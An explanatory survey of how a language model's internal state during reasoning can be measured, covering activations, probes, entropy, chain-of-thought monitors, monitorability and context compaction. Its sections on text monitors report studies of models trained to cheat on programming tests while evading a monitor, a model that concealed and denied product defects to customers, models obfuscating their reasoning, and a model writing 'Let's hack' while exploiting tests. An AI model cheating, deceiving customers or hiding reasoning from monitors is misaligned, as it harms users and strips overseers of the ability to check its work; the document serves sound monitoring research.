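# Measuring and monitoring a language model's internal state during multi-step reasoning

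## What is a language model's state while it reasons?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. It writes by repeatedly choosing one of these pieces and adding it to the text. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer, which can take tens of thousands of words on a hard problem. The computation that produces each word contains far more information than the word itself, but few people examine that computation.

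A language model's "state" partway through a problem could mean the text so far, the probabilities for the next token, the answers the model would reach if it carried on, or the activations inside the network. These are different quantities, and they can support different conclusions about how far the model has got.

A small invented problem makes the differences easier to see. A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? The right answer is 16:25. The tempting wrong answer is 16:45, which comes from converting 95 minutes to 1 hour 55 minutes instead of 1 hour 35 minutes.

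### How a model produces one token

Before the network runs, a fixed program splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The network then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, each vector has 8,192 entries, according to *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 80 in this model.

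Each layer does two things. An attention module lets every position collect information from the positions before it, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each position separately. Neither module replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, so that, leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

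h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. If one counts only the vector that leaves each layer, Llama-3.1-70B computes 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 activation values for every token it handles.

An attention module computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the current query with the keys of all positions up to the current one, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The keys and values of earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache's size per token is 2 (a key and a value) × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head. For Llama-3-70B, Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is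 the New Memory Wall*, calculates 327,680 bytes per token at two bytes a number, or 42 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. Other designs store less per token, though their caches still grow with every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose it has written "95 minutes is 1 hour and" in answer to the train problem. It might give "35" a probability of 0.70, "55" a probability of 0.25, and all other tokens a combined 0.05. A sampling program draws one token, say "35", and appends it to the text. The new token then enters the first layer, and the process repeats. The token contains no record of the 0.25 probability the model gave to "55".

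### What a reasoning model adds

A reasoning model runs this same loop but differs in its training and the length of its output. In reinforcement learning, a training program lets the model attempt a problem, scores the attempt and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, credit DeepSeek-R1 with showing that this can substantially improve mathematical reasoning when the score comes from an automatic check of the answer. The model writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then its answer. A trace is the complete written reasoning from one attempt at a problem.

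The extra text matters because a single pass through the network has a fixed depth. A longer prompt adds positions that are processed in parallel, but an 80-layer model still applies only 80 layers. A result can go through the layers again only if the model outputs it as a token, which is then fed back in at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the chain as working memory because it is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. Wang (2025) notes in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* that the model can write to this memory but can't delete or overwrite what is already there.

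He, Fan and colleagues (2026) formalized the depth argument in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth computation can reach on it, and they prove that a transformer cannot exceed this ceiling when its chain is replaced with something unrelated to the chain's content. They then trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements of a finite group. A shallow computation can do no better than guess at this task once the sequence is long enough. The models solved every length tested when they had a written running product, but fell to chance when the chain was erased. Erasing the chain also lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights by between 0.52 and 0.82 on the MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, while shuffling its tokens reduced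 it as much as erasing the whole chain.

The theorems apply to tasks whose inputs grow without limit, and nobody knows how well a model could do on MATH-500 or AIME without a chain of thought. The mathematics results therefore show how much these models depended on their chains, but not whether another model would need one. A large model may well work out the train's arrival time in a single pass and write the steps down afterwards. Even a chain that a model depends on can misrepresent its reasoning or omit part of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that relevant reasoning can be missing from the text even on hard tasks.

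### The exact state

For an ordinary transformer there is a clean answer to the question of what its state is. Let x be the prompt and y_1 … y_t the tokens written so far. The probabilities of the next token depend on these tokens and on the weights, and the weights do not change while the model runs. The exact state, meaning everything one needs in order to determine those probabilities, is then the prefix:

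s_t = (x, y_1, …, y_t).

Reinforcement learning researchers use this definition when they describe a language model as a Markov decision process, their standard formalism for making choices in sequence. Yang and colleagues set out the correspondence (their numbering is one token behind the numbering here). The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the model. Appending the token produces the next state. The reward is usually zero until the end, when a checker scores the final answer. Only the draw of the token is random, so once the model has drawn "35", only one next state is possible.

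A process is Markov if its next state depends only on its current state, not on earlier ones. Here that is true by definition, because the current state includes the full history. The weather would also be Markov if each day's state were a record of all weather up to that day. Calling the process Markov therefore adds nothing to what is known about language models. A smaller description of the state may not be Markov, so the property has to be tested there.

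The same construction works with larger units. Wang defines the state as the question and the reasoning steps so far, and the action as a whole new step. The probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. These definitions depend on where one step ends and the next begins, and splitting the text at sentence breaks, paragraph breaks or changes of topic gives different steps.

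In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prefer to call the key-value cache the state. For an ordinary transformer this makes little difference, because the preceding text determines the cache. The distinction matters when the operator saves memory by discarding cached tokens that seem unimportant, which is one of the families of methods Singh reviews. The model then computes next-token probabilities from an incomplete cache, so an observer needs to know the discarding rule as well as the text. Latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps in vectors or repeated layers instead of written text, also weakens the case for treating the text as the state, but for a different reason.

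The exact state is too specific to be of much use. One run on the train problem contains "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes" and another "95 min = 1 h 35 min". Any reader would put them at the same place in the solution, but their exact states differ and always will, because adding tokens to a prefix doesn't change the earlier ones. *TDRM* (2025) describes the state space as containing every possible token sequence. If a model had just two reasonable choices at each of 300 positions, it could write about 10^90 different prefixes, so practically every long prefix occurs only once. We therefore can't use records of past runs to estimate how often a model that reaches a given state goes wrong, since only one run ever reached it.

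### What activations can add to the text

For someone who has the weights, the activations of an ordinary transformer hold no information that the text does not. Attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* states (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026). Anyone with the prefix and the weights can run the network again and obtain every activation, apart from small rounding differences. The general rule is the data processing inequality from information theory, by which no computation on a message can increase the information that the message carries about something else.

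In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token, so that vector identifies the prompt. They treat the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. It is not zero everywhere, because they can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They also show that ordinary gradient training from random starting weights does not move a model onto that set. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. The result can fail in some cases, such as when two tokens share one starting vector or when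 the weights are rounded to a coarse grid.

One can also recover the text from the network's vectors. If the first tokens are known, one tries candidates for the next token until the network reproduces the observed vector, then repeats the process for the following token. Słowikowski and Majewski used a slower variant of this search on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. They needed the vectors at every position, and they recovered only 66.9% with a narrower search.

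*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to next-token probabilities. If the sketch is right, hardly any two prefixes give identical predictions, so merging those that do would barely shrink the exact state. Anyone who wants to treat two prefixes as equal has to decide how much difference to ignore.

"Different" is a weak property, however. Two vectors may differ in the seventh decimal place, and a proof that they differ says nothing about how hard it is to extract a given fact from either of them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build their theory on this gap. Their example is an encrypted message. In the classical sense it carries all the information in the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.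 For everybody else it carries next to nothing until someone decrypts it. They define the usable information in X about Y, for an observer who is restricted to a family V of predictors, as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the actual outcome.

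Suppose that half of all recorded traces on problems like the train problem end in the right answer. Without further information, the average surprise about the outcome is 1 bit. If the best simple classifier that counts words in the prefix lowers this to 0.9 bits, and an equally simple classifier on the activations lowers it to 0.4, then the text has 0.1 bits of usable information and the activations have 0.6, even though both contain the same classical information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about computed features in general, which create no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

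Activations can be worth examining even when the text already determines the answer. The words "leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes" fix the arrival time at 16:25, but a reader has to do the sum. The model may already have done it by its middle layers, in a form that a simple classifier can detect. A claim that activations reveal something "hidden" in the text then means that extracting it from the text would take more work. A classifier on activations may also succeed merely by recovering what the text plainly states, so its accuracy means little until someone has tried the same prediction from the text.

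### What a usable summary has to do

The exact state is too specific to compare, so every practical method replaces it with a state summary, which is a label, number, vector or sentence that represents the prefix for some purpose. Researchers have to choose the purpose before the summary, because a summary that predicts whether the final answer will be right may be useless for predicting what the model will write next. If a summary predicts nothing, no observation can show that it is wrong.

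A summary of the model's state also has to mean the same thing in different traces. "Token 400" is easy to record, but one run may have finished by then while another is still restating the question. A quantity that takes an hour to compute can be useful for research, but it is too slow for someone who wants to interrupt a running model. And because a summary discards nearly everything, its users need to know what it discards, or they will assume that nothing is wrong with the parts it leaves out.

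The candidates differ most in that last respect. Take the prefix that ends "95 minutes is 1 hour and", with invented values throughout:

| Candidate | What one might find at this point | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | The model is converting minutes into hours | Anything computed but not written |
| Next-token probabilities | "35" at 0.70, "55" at 0.25 | Everything after the next token |
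| Sampled outcomes | Of 100 continuations, 80 end at 16:25 and 20 at 16:45 | How each continuation got there |
| Activations, through a classifier | 0.73 for "will end correctly" | Every property the classifier was not built to predict |
| Verbal description of the activations | "Converting a duration, unsure about the minutes" | Whatever the description omits; it may also contain inventions |

The token "55" has a probability of 0.25, but only 20 of the 100 continuations end at 16:45, because the model sometimes makes the error and later corrects it. A continuation sampled from a prefix to its end is called a rollout. The probabilities of the different final answers form the outcome distribution, which we estimate here from the 80/20 split among the rollouts. The continuation value is the probability of ending in a correct answer, here about 0.8. Estimating it took 100 further runs of the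 model, whereas the next-token probabilities required no extra runs because the model computes them whenever it generates a token.

### Probes, AUROC, calibration and entropy

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, 0.9 and 0.4, and the probe has weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.4. The sum is 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.0, which the logistic function turns into 0.73, the value in the table. A successful probe shows that information about the property is available in the activations but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it.

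AUROC measures how well a probe, or any other score, separates two groups. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two traces that end at the right answer, 16:25, have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two that end at a wrong answer, 16:45, have scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one right and one wrong trace, the score orders three correctly and fails on 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75.

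AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged, although the scores can then no longer all be sensible probabilities. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the prefixes that receive it end in the right answer. Among 100 prefixes with a calibrated score of 0.8, about 80 should end in the right answer. If only 60 do, the score is overconfident, even if it ranks prefixes well.

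Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. The outcome distribution in the table, 0.8 and 0.2, has an entropy of 0.72 bits. An even split between two answers has 1 bit, and certainty has 0. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so a model with a probability of 0.8 of ending at 16:45 and 0.2 of ending at 16:25 also has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

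## How much of the state can be read from the written reasoning?

The written reasoning is the easiest of these candidates to examine because the model already produces it and reading it doesn't require access to the weights. Researchers who use it to measure the model's internal state must still decide where in the trace to measure and how to check whether the measurement is right.

### Cutting a trace into steps

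Researchers usually report where something happened in a trace as a step number, so they need a rule that cuts the text into steps. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, define steps through a delimiter, a piece of text that marks a boundary. If the delimiter occurs at positions r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on in the output y, step i is the text between two neighbouring occurrences:

s_i = y[r_(i−1) : r_i].

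Definitions of a reasoning step differ by model, problem and research goal. The vast majority of studies split steps at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). This rule is simple and always gives the same cuts, but it works badly for models that use single line breaks. It can also put an explanation in one step and the equation it explains in the next, as *StepWiser* (2025) points out.

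Many researchers adjust the rule for dividing reasoning into steps. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) also splits long paragraphs at sentences that begin with words such as "Wait" or "So", then merges any piece shorter than 12 words into the step before it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merges neighbouring steps until at most 100 remain, because its later analysis takes a lot of compute. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argues for analysing traces sentence by sentence.

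These choices can change the results of later measurements. Suppose a model solves the train problem in one paragraph: "The train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. 95 minutes is 1 hour 55 minutes, which gives an arrival time of 16:45. Wait, 95 minus 60 is 35. So the journey takes 1 hour 35 minutes and the train arrives at 16:25."

| Cutting rule | Steps | Is there a cut between the error and its correction? |
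|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 1 | No |
| Connecting words, with short pieces merged | 2 | No |
| Sentences | 4 | Yes |

A researcher might now use forced answering, which cuts the trace after a step and makes the model answer immediately. Only the sentence rule allows a cut right after the error, where the model would probably answer 16:45. With the other two rules, the researcher would see no sign that the model was ever heading for a wrong answer.

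There is little direct evidence on which rule for splitting a trace into steps is best, and *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the empirical validation of such rules as limited. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared splitting by paragraph with splitting by sentence on 100 traces. Splitting by sentence raised the average number of steps from 111.7 to 182.3 and the share of steps containing a single kind of reasoning from 73.2% to 89.0%. The overall mix of kinds of reasoning changed less, by at most 6.15% for any one kind. A statistic about whole traces may therefore remain usable after a change of rule, even though the step numbers change.

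A language model can also split the trace into steps. *Reasoning Jury* warns that the splits vary between attempts and that the model may alter the text as it copies it. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) tells the model to return pieces that join up into exactly the original trace, which a program can check. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared a keyword rule's splits with GPT-5 Mini's on 545 traces. The two agreed on 91.5% of the rule's steps. Nearly all the others were too long because they joined text that GPT-5 Mini had separated, and such steps can hide both an error and its correction.

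### What a text monitor does

A text monitor is a language model that reads another model's written reasoning and judges it. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, the monitor is Gemini 2.5 Flash. It receives a multiple-choice question, the possible answers and the first part of a trace, and predicts which answer the other model will most likely choose if it continues. The prompt includes an instruction to use only evidence from the reasoning so far, and a warning that models often review all the options early on. Safety monitors work the same way but look for signs of misbehaviour, such as code written to pass a test without solving the task.

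Researchers score a monitor by comparing its judgements with what the model then did. Accuracy alone can mislead when misbehaviour is rare. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a customer-support model that seldom lied about product defects. The monitor classified 97.8% of the runs correctly but caught none of the deceptive ones. It is therefore better to report recall (the share of bad cases the monitor catches) along with the false-positive rate (the share of good cases it flags).

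The result also depends on which text the monitor reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints and looked for admissions that a hint had influenced them. A monitor that read only the final answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning contained such an admission. In a further 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

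An earlier paper by some of the same researchers gives a formal account of what a monitor gains from the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought, O for the output and Y for the property of interest, such as whether the code cheats. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees X and Z, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only X. If the prompt alone allows 50% accuracy and the chain raises this to 80%, the uplift is 0.3. They prove that

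0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) between the property Y and the chain Z is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from seeing Z when X is already known. It equals H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z), where H is entropy. A chain must also carry information about the output O to give any uplift, but that is not sufficient. For instance, it might determine the variable names in a program without revealing anything about whether the program cheats.

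Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. A monitor may misjudge what the model will output after a chain of thought, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. It may also misjudge whether that output has the property being monitored, which they call the elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem in current models, which have little ability to hide messages in innocent-looking text. If a model did write in a private code, the best monitor might be a copy of that model, since a copy makes the same predictions about what follows the chain.

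### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify properties of a model's behaviour from the evidence available to it. It differs from faithfulness, which is whether the text describes the computation that took place. A chain of thought can leave out part of that computation and still reveal a plan to cheat. Anwar and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, including *Monitoring Monitorability* by researchers at OpenAI, as evidence that access to the chain often improves monitoring substantially.

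One can also rate the text directly instead of testing predictions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) uses a language model to score each chain from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the model's answer. The paper scores only chains that lead to correct answers on hard problems, because the model may not have needed the chain on easy ones.

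In a test of the scores, encoding the text of good chains or rewriting it in an invented language sharply reduced legibility, and deleting important steps reduced coverage. On unaltered chains from five reasoning models, average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%.

These high scores don't show that monitors would catch misbehaviour. Emmons and colleagues did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor, and they say that their scores cannot replace such tests. A model could also settle on an answer early and then write out a complete derivation, which would get the highest coverage score. The five models are all from 2025, so the scores may not apply to newer ones.

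### Why some reasoning may have to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak and dozens of co-authors from AI companies and research institutes, gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in a model's written reasoning. The first is necessity. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it must write out intermediate results to complete a long series of dependent steps. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. For example, models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

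A model may write out its reasoning because it needs to or only out of habit, and under pressure it could lose the habit more easily than the need. The paper says it is unclear how much of the monitoring success so far depends on each. Monitoring also requires text that a reader can understand. The paper suggests that current models use words in their ordinary senses because they first learned from human writing. Some harmful actions may also need so little reasoning that a model could carry them out without writing anything revealing.

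"Chain of Thought Monitorability" describes several ways in which monitorability could decline. More reinforcement learning might make the written reasoning drift from readable language, since the reward depends only on the result. Developers might reward chains of thought for being short or looking harmless. Training the final answers to look good could also affect the chains, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might replace written chains with latent reasoning. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. It makes no recommendation on showing chains to users, because public exposure could create pressure to make them look safe.

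Later evidence is mixed. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that models learned to obfuscate their reasoning in some earlier experiments, while in others the text stayed legible under similar pressure. Anwar and colleagues found that obfuscation can arise even when no reward depends on the chain of thought. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found lower monitorability on harder tasks, which fits poorly with the idea that difficult tasks force models to write out their reasoning. Both can be true, since a hard task may force a model to write more without making the text easier to interpret.

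### Summaries of the reasoning

A summary of a trace is shorter and easier to read, but the reader doesn't choose what it leaves out. Some AI companies show their customers only a summary. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists OpenAI's reasoning models among those that show summaries instead of the underlying tokens. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning in some Claude models was about five times as long as the displayed summary, and that one summary of a mathematical solution covered only the formatting of the answer. An outside monitor that reads only the summary therefore can't tell whether a step missing from it was also missing from the trace.

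A summary can also replace the text it describes. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. When its accumulated text approaches the model's length limit, the surrounding software replaces the old text with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Engineers call this compaction. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent writes the summary itself and keeps its most recent turns unchanged. At the next compaction, it summarises the earlier summary along with everything since. *RECAP* (2026) describes this process formally.

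*Slipstream* (2026) describes the accumulated text as the agent's working state. After compaction, the exact state is the shorter text, much of which is the summary. Anything the summary omits can no longer affect the agent's next token unless the agent finds it again elsewhere.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what agents lose during compaction. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The test covered only two programs, and a language model judged which rules were missing. In records of real users working with agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often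 as descriptions of what to build.

This loss did not show up in task scores. For the two models that had million-token context windows and compacted regularly, scores hardly changed whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues explain that the agents could reread their work from files, while the rules existed only in the discarded text. Removing the agents' reasoning before making the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers from 0.59 to 0.43, but two other models showed no such drop.

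Summaries can also add material that wasn't in the original text. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts and found that most call for decisions and next steps. Once the original text is gone, the agent can't distinguish a plan the summariser made up from a fact the agent observed. The paper's remedy is to check each summary entry against the recorded results of the agent's actions and delete entries that contain only plans or interpretations.

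Summaries are easier to specify when designers know in advance which facts matter. *Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) used one prompted model to write commands for a simulated robot arm and another to update a structured record of the blocks on a table, including which were dirty and which lay on top of others. This system completed between 40% and 55% of the test sequences in three domains, while a version that relied on the history of actions completed none. The record sometimes contained invented facts, such as the cleanliness of a block that nobody had described.

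### Making the answer depend on the text alone

One can also train a model so that its text has to carry the state. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, remove the question before the model answers, leaving only the written reasoning. They define a Markovian language model as a tuple

M = (𝒪, 𝒮, π, u, s_1).

Here 𝒪 is the set of observations, such as questions and answers, and 𝒮 is the set of states, which are pieces of reasoning text. The update function u takes an observation and the current state and gives probabilities for the next state. The policy π predicts the next observation from the state alone. The starting state s_1 is a short prompt. Given a question q, the model writes a reasoning text s_2 using u(q, s_1), then answers using π(s_2). The Markov property holds here because the model has no access to the history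 when it answers, whereas in an ordinary model it holds because the state includes the whole history.

Training rewards chains that make the right observations likely. For observations x_1 to x_T, the reward and the informativeness objective are

R_θ = Σ_t [ln π_θ(x_t | s_t) − ln π′(x_t | s′_t)],  J(θ) = E[R_θ],

where θ stands for the trainable weights, and π′ and s′_t come from a frozen copy of the original model. E is the average over sampled runs. If the trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after reading its own chain, and the frozen model gives it 0.2 after reading the chain it wrote, that answer contributes ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = 1.39.

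Viteri and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The Markovian model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, while a comparison model that still had access to the question scored 63.3%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the Markovian model scored slightly higher than the comparison model (79.9% against 78.6%), but on MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, it scored well below it (55.5% against 68.7%). Corrupting the chain lowered the probability of the right answer more in the Markovian models. Other models, including the much older GPT-2, could also use the chains.

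Other models can use the chains, which suggests that the text contains ordinary reasoning rather than a private code. But this doesn't show why the model wrote a particular chain. The model sees the question while writing, so it could be justifying an answer it has already worked out.

### Rewarding text that predicts the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves the question in view and instead rewards the mutual information between chain and output, I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z). For each prompt x, the model writes n chains z_1 … z_n with outputs o_1 … o_n. The reward for pair i is

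r_i = (1/|o_i|) [ln π(o_i | x, z_i) − ln((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))],

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose that one of four chains for the train problem gives the output "16:25" a probability of 0.9 and the other three give it 0.1 each. The average is 0.3, so before division by length the first chain earns ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. If all four chains gave it 0.9, each would earn zero, because the output would not depend on which chain the model had written.

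The method caps the rewards for the most informative chains so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalises changes in what the model outputs after a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could increase mutual information by using a harmless word as a code for a particular answer. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a specific one.

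Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to write shorter chains of thought. This training lowered its scores for legibility and coverage. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On the AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

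The researchers had also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. It cheated in 86.3% of runs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated in 26.6% of runs and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but its false-positive rate rose to 20.1%.

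The remaining test model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to conceal product defects from customers. It had read invented documents about concealment and a monitor that checked for it. The new training reduced outright denials of a defect from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant runs, and raised recall on the remaining denials from 39.5% to 93.1%.

According to the paper's abstract, the method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability, but several of these figures don't support a claim that strong. The training changed what the models did as well as what they wrote. In the programming test, most of the improvement came from the model writing reasoning that led to correct code, so better monitoring accounts for only part of it. The researchers had deliberately damaged all three models, and they say the method still needs testing on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

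They also applied the method to models they had not damaged and measured how well monitors could predict unsafe responses from partial chains. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the better of two text monitors improved with the training from 63.8% to 74.6% in balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases), and a linear probe on the last token's activations improved from 71.4% to 80.2%. The probe beat both text monitors on all three sets of requests, before and after the training. Since the text determines the activations, the gap reflects how much these monitors extracted from the text, and a better text monitor might close it.

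## What do probabilities and sampled continuations measure?

Text monitors and probes extract information from an existing trace. Researchers can also estimate what the model is likely to do next, either by reading the probabilities it computes or by sampling many continuations from the same point. They describe the results of both methods as the model's "uncertainty", which can mean uncertainty about the next token, about the answer the model would give if it had to stop now, or about the answer it will give if it keeps reasoning.

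### Three kinds of uncertainty

Write s_t for the prefix and p for the model's probabilities. Next-token entropy sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

H_next(s_t) = −Σ_v p(v | s_t) log₂ p(v | s_t).

To measure uncertainty about the answer now, a researcher appends a fixed text e that ends the reasoning and asks for an answer. If f_t(a) = p(a | s_t, e) is the probability that the model then gives answer a, the forced-answer entropy is

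H_now(s_t) = −Σ_a f_t(a) log₂ f_t(a).

If the researcher adds nothing and lets the model finish, the probability o_t(a) of ending in answer a is the total probability of all continuations that end in a. These probabilities make up the outcome distribution, and its entropy is

H_end(s_t) = −Σ_a o_t(a) log₂ o_t(a).

Next-token entropy needs no extra runs. Forced answering takes one short extra generation per prefix, or several to estimate the whole distribution of forced answers. Estimating the outcome distribution takes many long generations per prefix.

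The three entropies can disagree in either direction. Here are invented values for three points in the train problem, where the right answer is 16:25 and the tempting wrong one is 16:45:

| The text so far ends with | Next token | Answer if forced now | Answer if the model goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "95 minutes is 1 hour and" | "35" 0.70, "55" 0.25, others 0.05: 1.08 bits | 16:25 0.50, 16:45 0.50: 1 bit | 16:25 0.80, 16:45 0.20: 0.72 bits |
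| "95 minutes is 1 hour and 55" | "minutes" 0.99: 0.08 bits | 16:45 0.99: 0.08 bits | 16:45 0.80, 16:25 0.20: 0.72 bits |
| "so the train arrives at 16:25." | "So", "Wait", "Let", "Therefore" 0.25 each: 2 bits | 16:25 1.00: 0 bits | 16:25 1.00: 0 bits |

After "55", the next word and the forced answer are both nearly certain, yet the model still corrects the error in a fifth of its continuations. Once the model has finished the sum, the answer is settled, but the next-token entropy is the highest in the table because the next sentence could start in several ways.

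### What next-token entropy tracks

Much of the interest in next-token entropy goes back to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025). It found that only a minority of tokens in a chain of thought have high entropy, and that many of these are connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "thus". The paper calls them forking tokens, since the reasoning can branch there. Reinforcement learning that updated the model only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy worked as well as updating on all of them, according to Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*

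Later work also finds that many branching points have high entropy, but many high-entropy tokens aren't branching points. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labelled the tokens that serve to plan the solution. Most of these had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served planning. The rest mostly reflected different ways to phrase the same thing. For example, *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes a position with high entropy because the model could write either "company" or "company's", a choice that hardly affects the solution. The paper therefore swaps in alternative tokens and samples continuations to see whether anything changes. Entropy can also be low at real shifts in the reasoning. *ARES* (2025) points out that a model may be nearly certain to write "but" or "however" at a major turn in the argument. It found that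 entropy averaged over a short window of tokens detected critical points better than the entropy of single tokens.

Papamichalis and Ruane show where the confusion comes from. They divide the vocabulary into a set of connectives and formatting tokens, which they call scaffold, and everything else, which they call content. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, then

H = H_b(s) + s·H_scaffold + (1 − s)·H_content.

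H_b(s) is the entropy of the choice between scaffold and content, and the other two terms are the entropies within each group. Suppose that after "1 hour 35 minutes." the model gives "So", "Then" and "Wait" a probability of 0.2 each and "14:50" the remaining 0.4. The total is 0.97 + 0.95 + 0 = 1.92 bits, none of which comes from choosing between content tokens. The choice between "35" and "55" a few words earlier had only 1.08 bits, but the answer depends on it, so ranking positions by total entropy would put the less important choice first.

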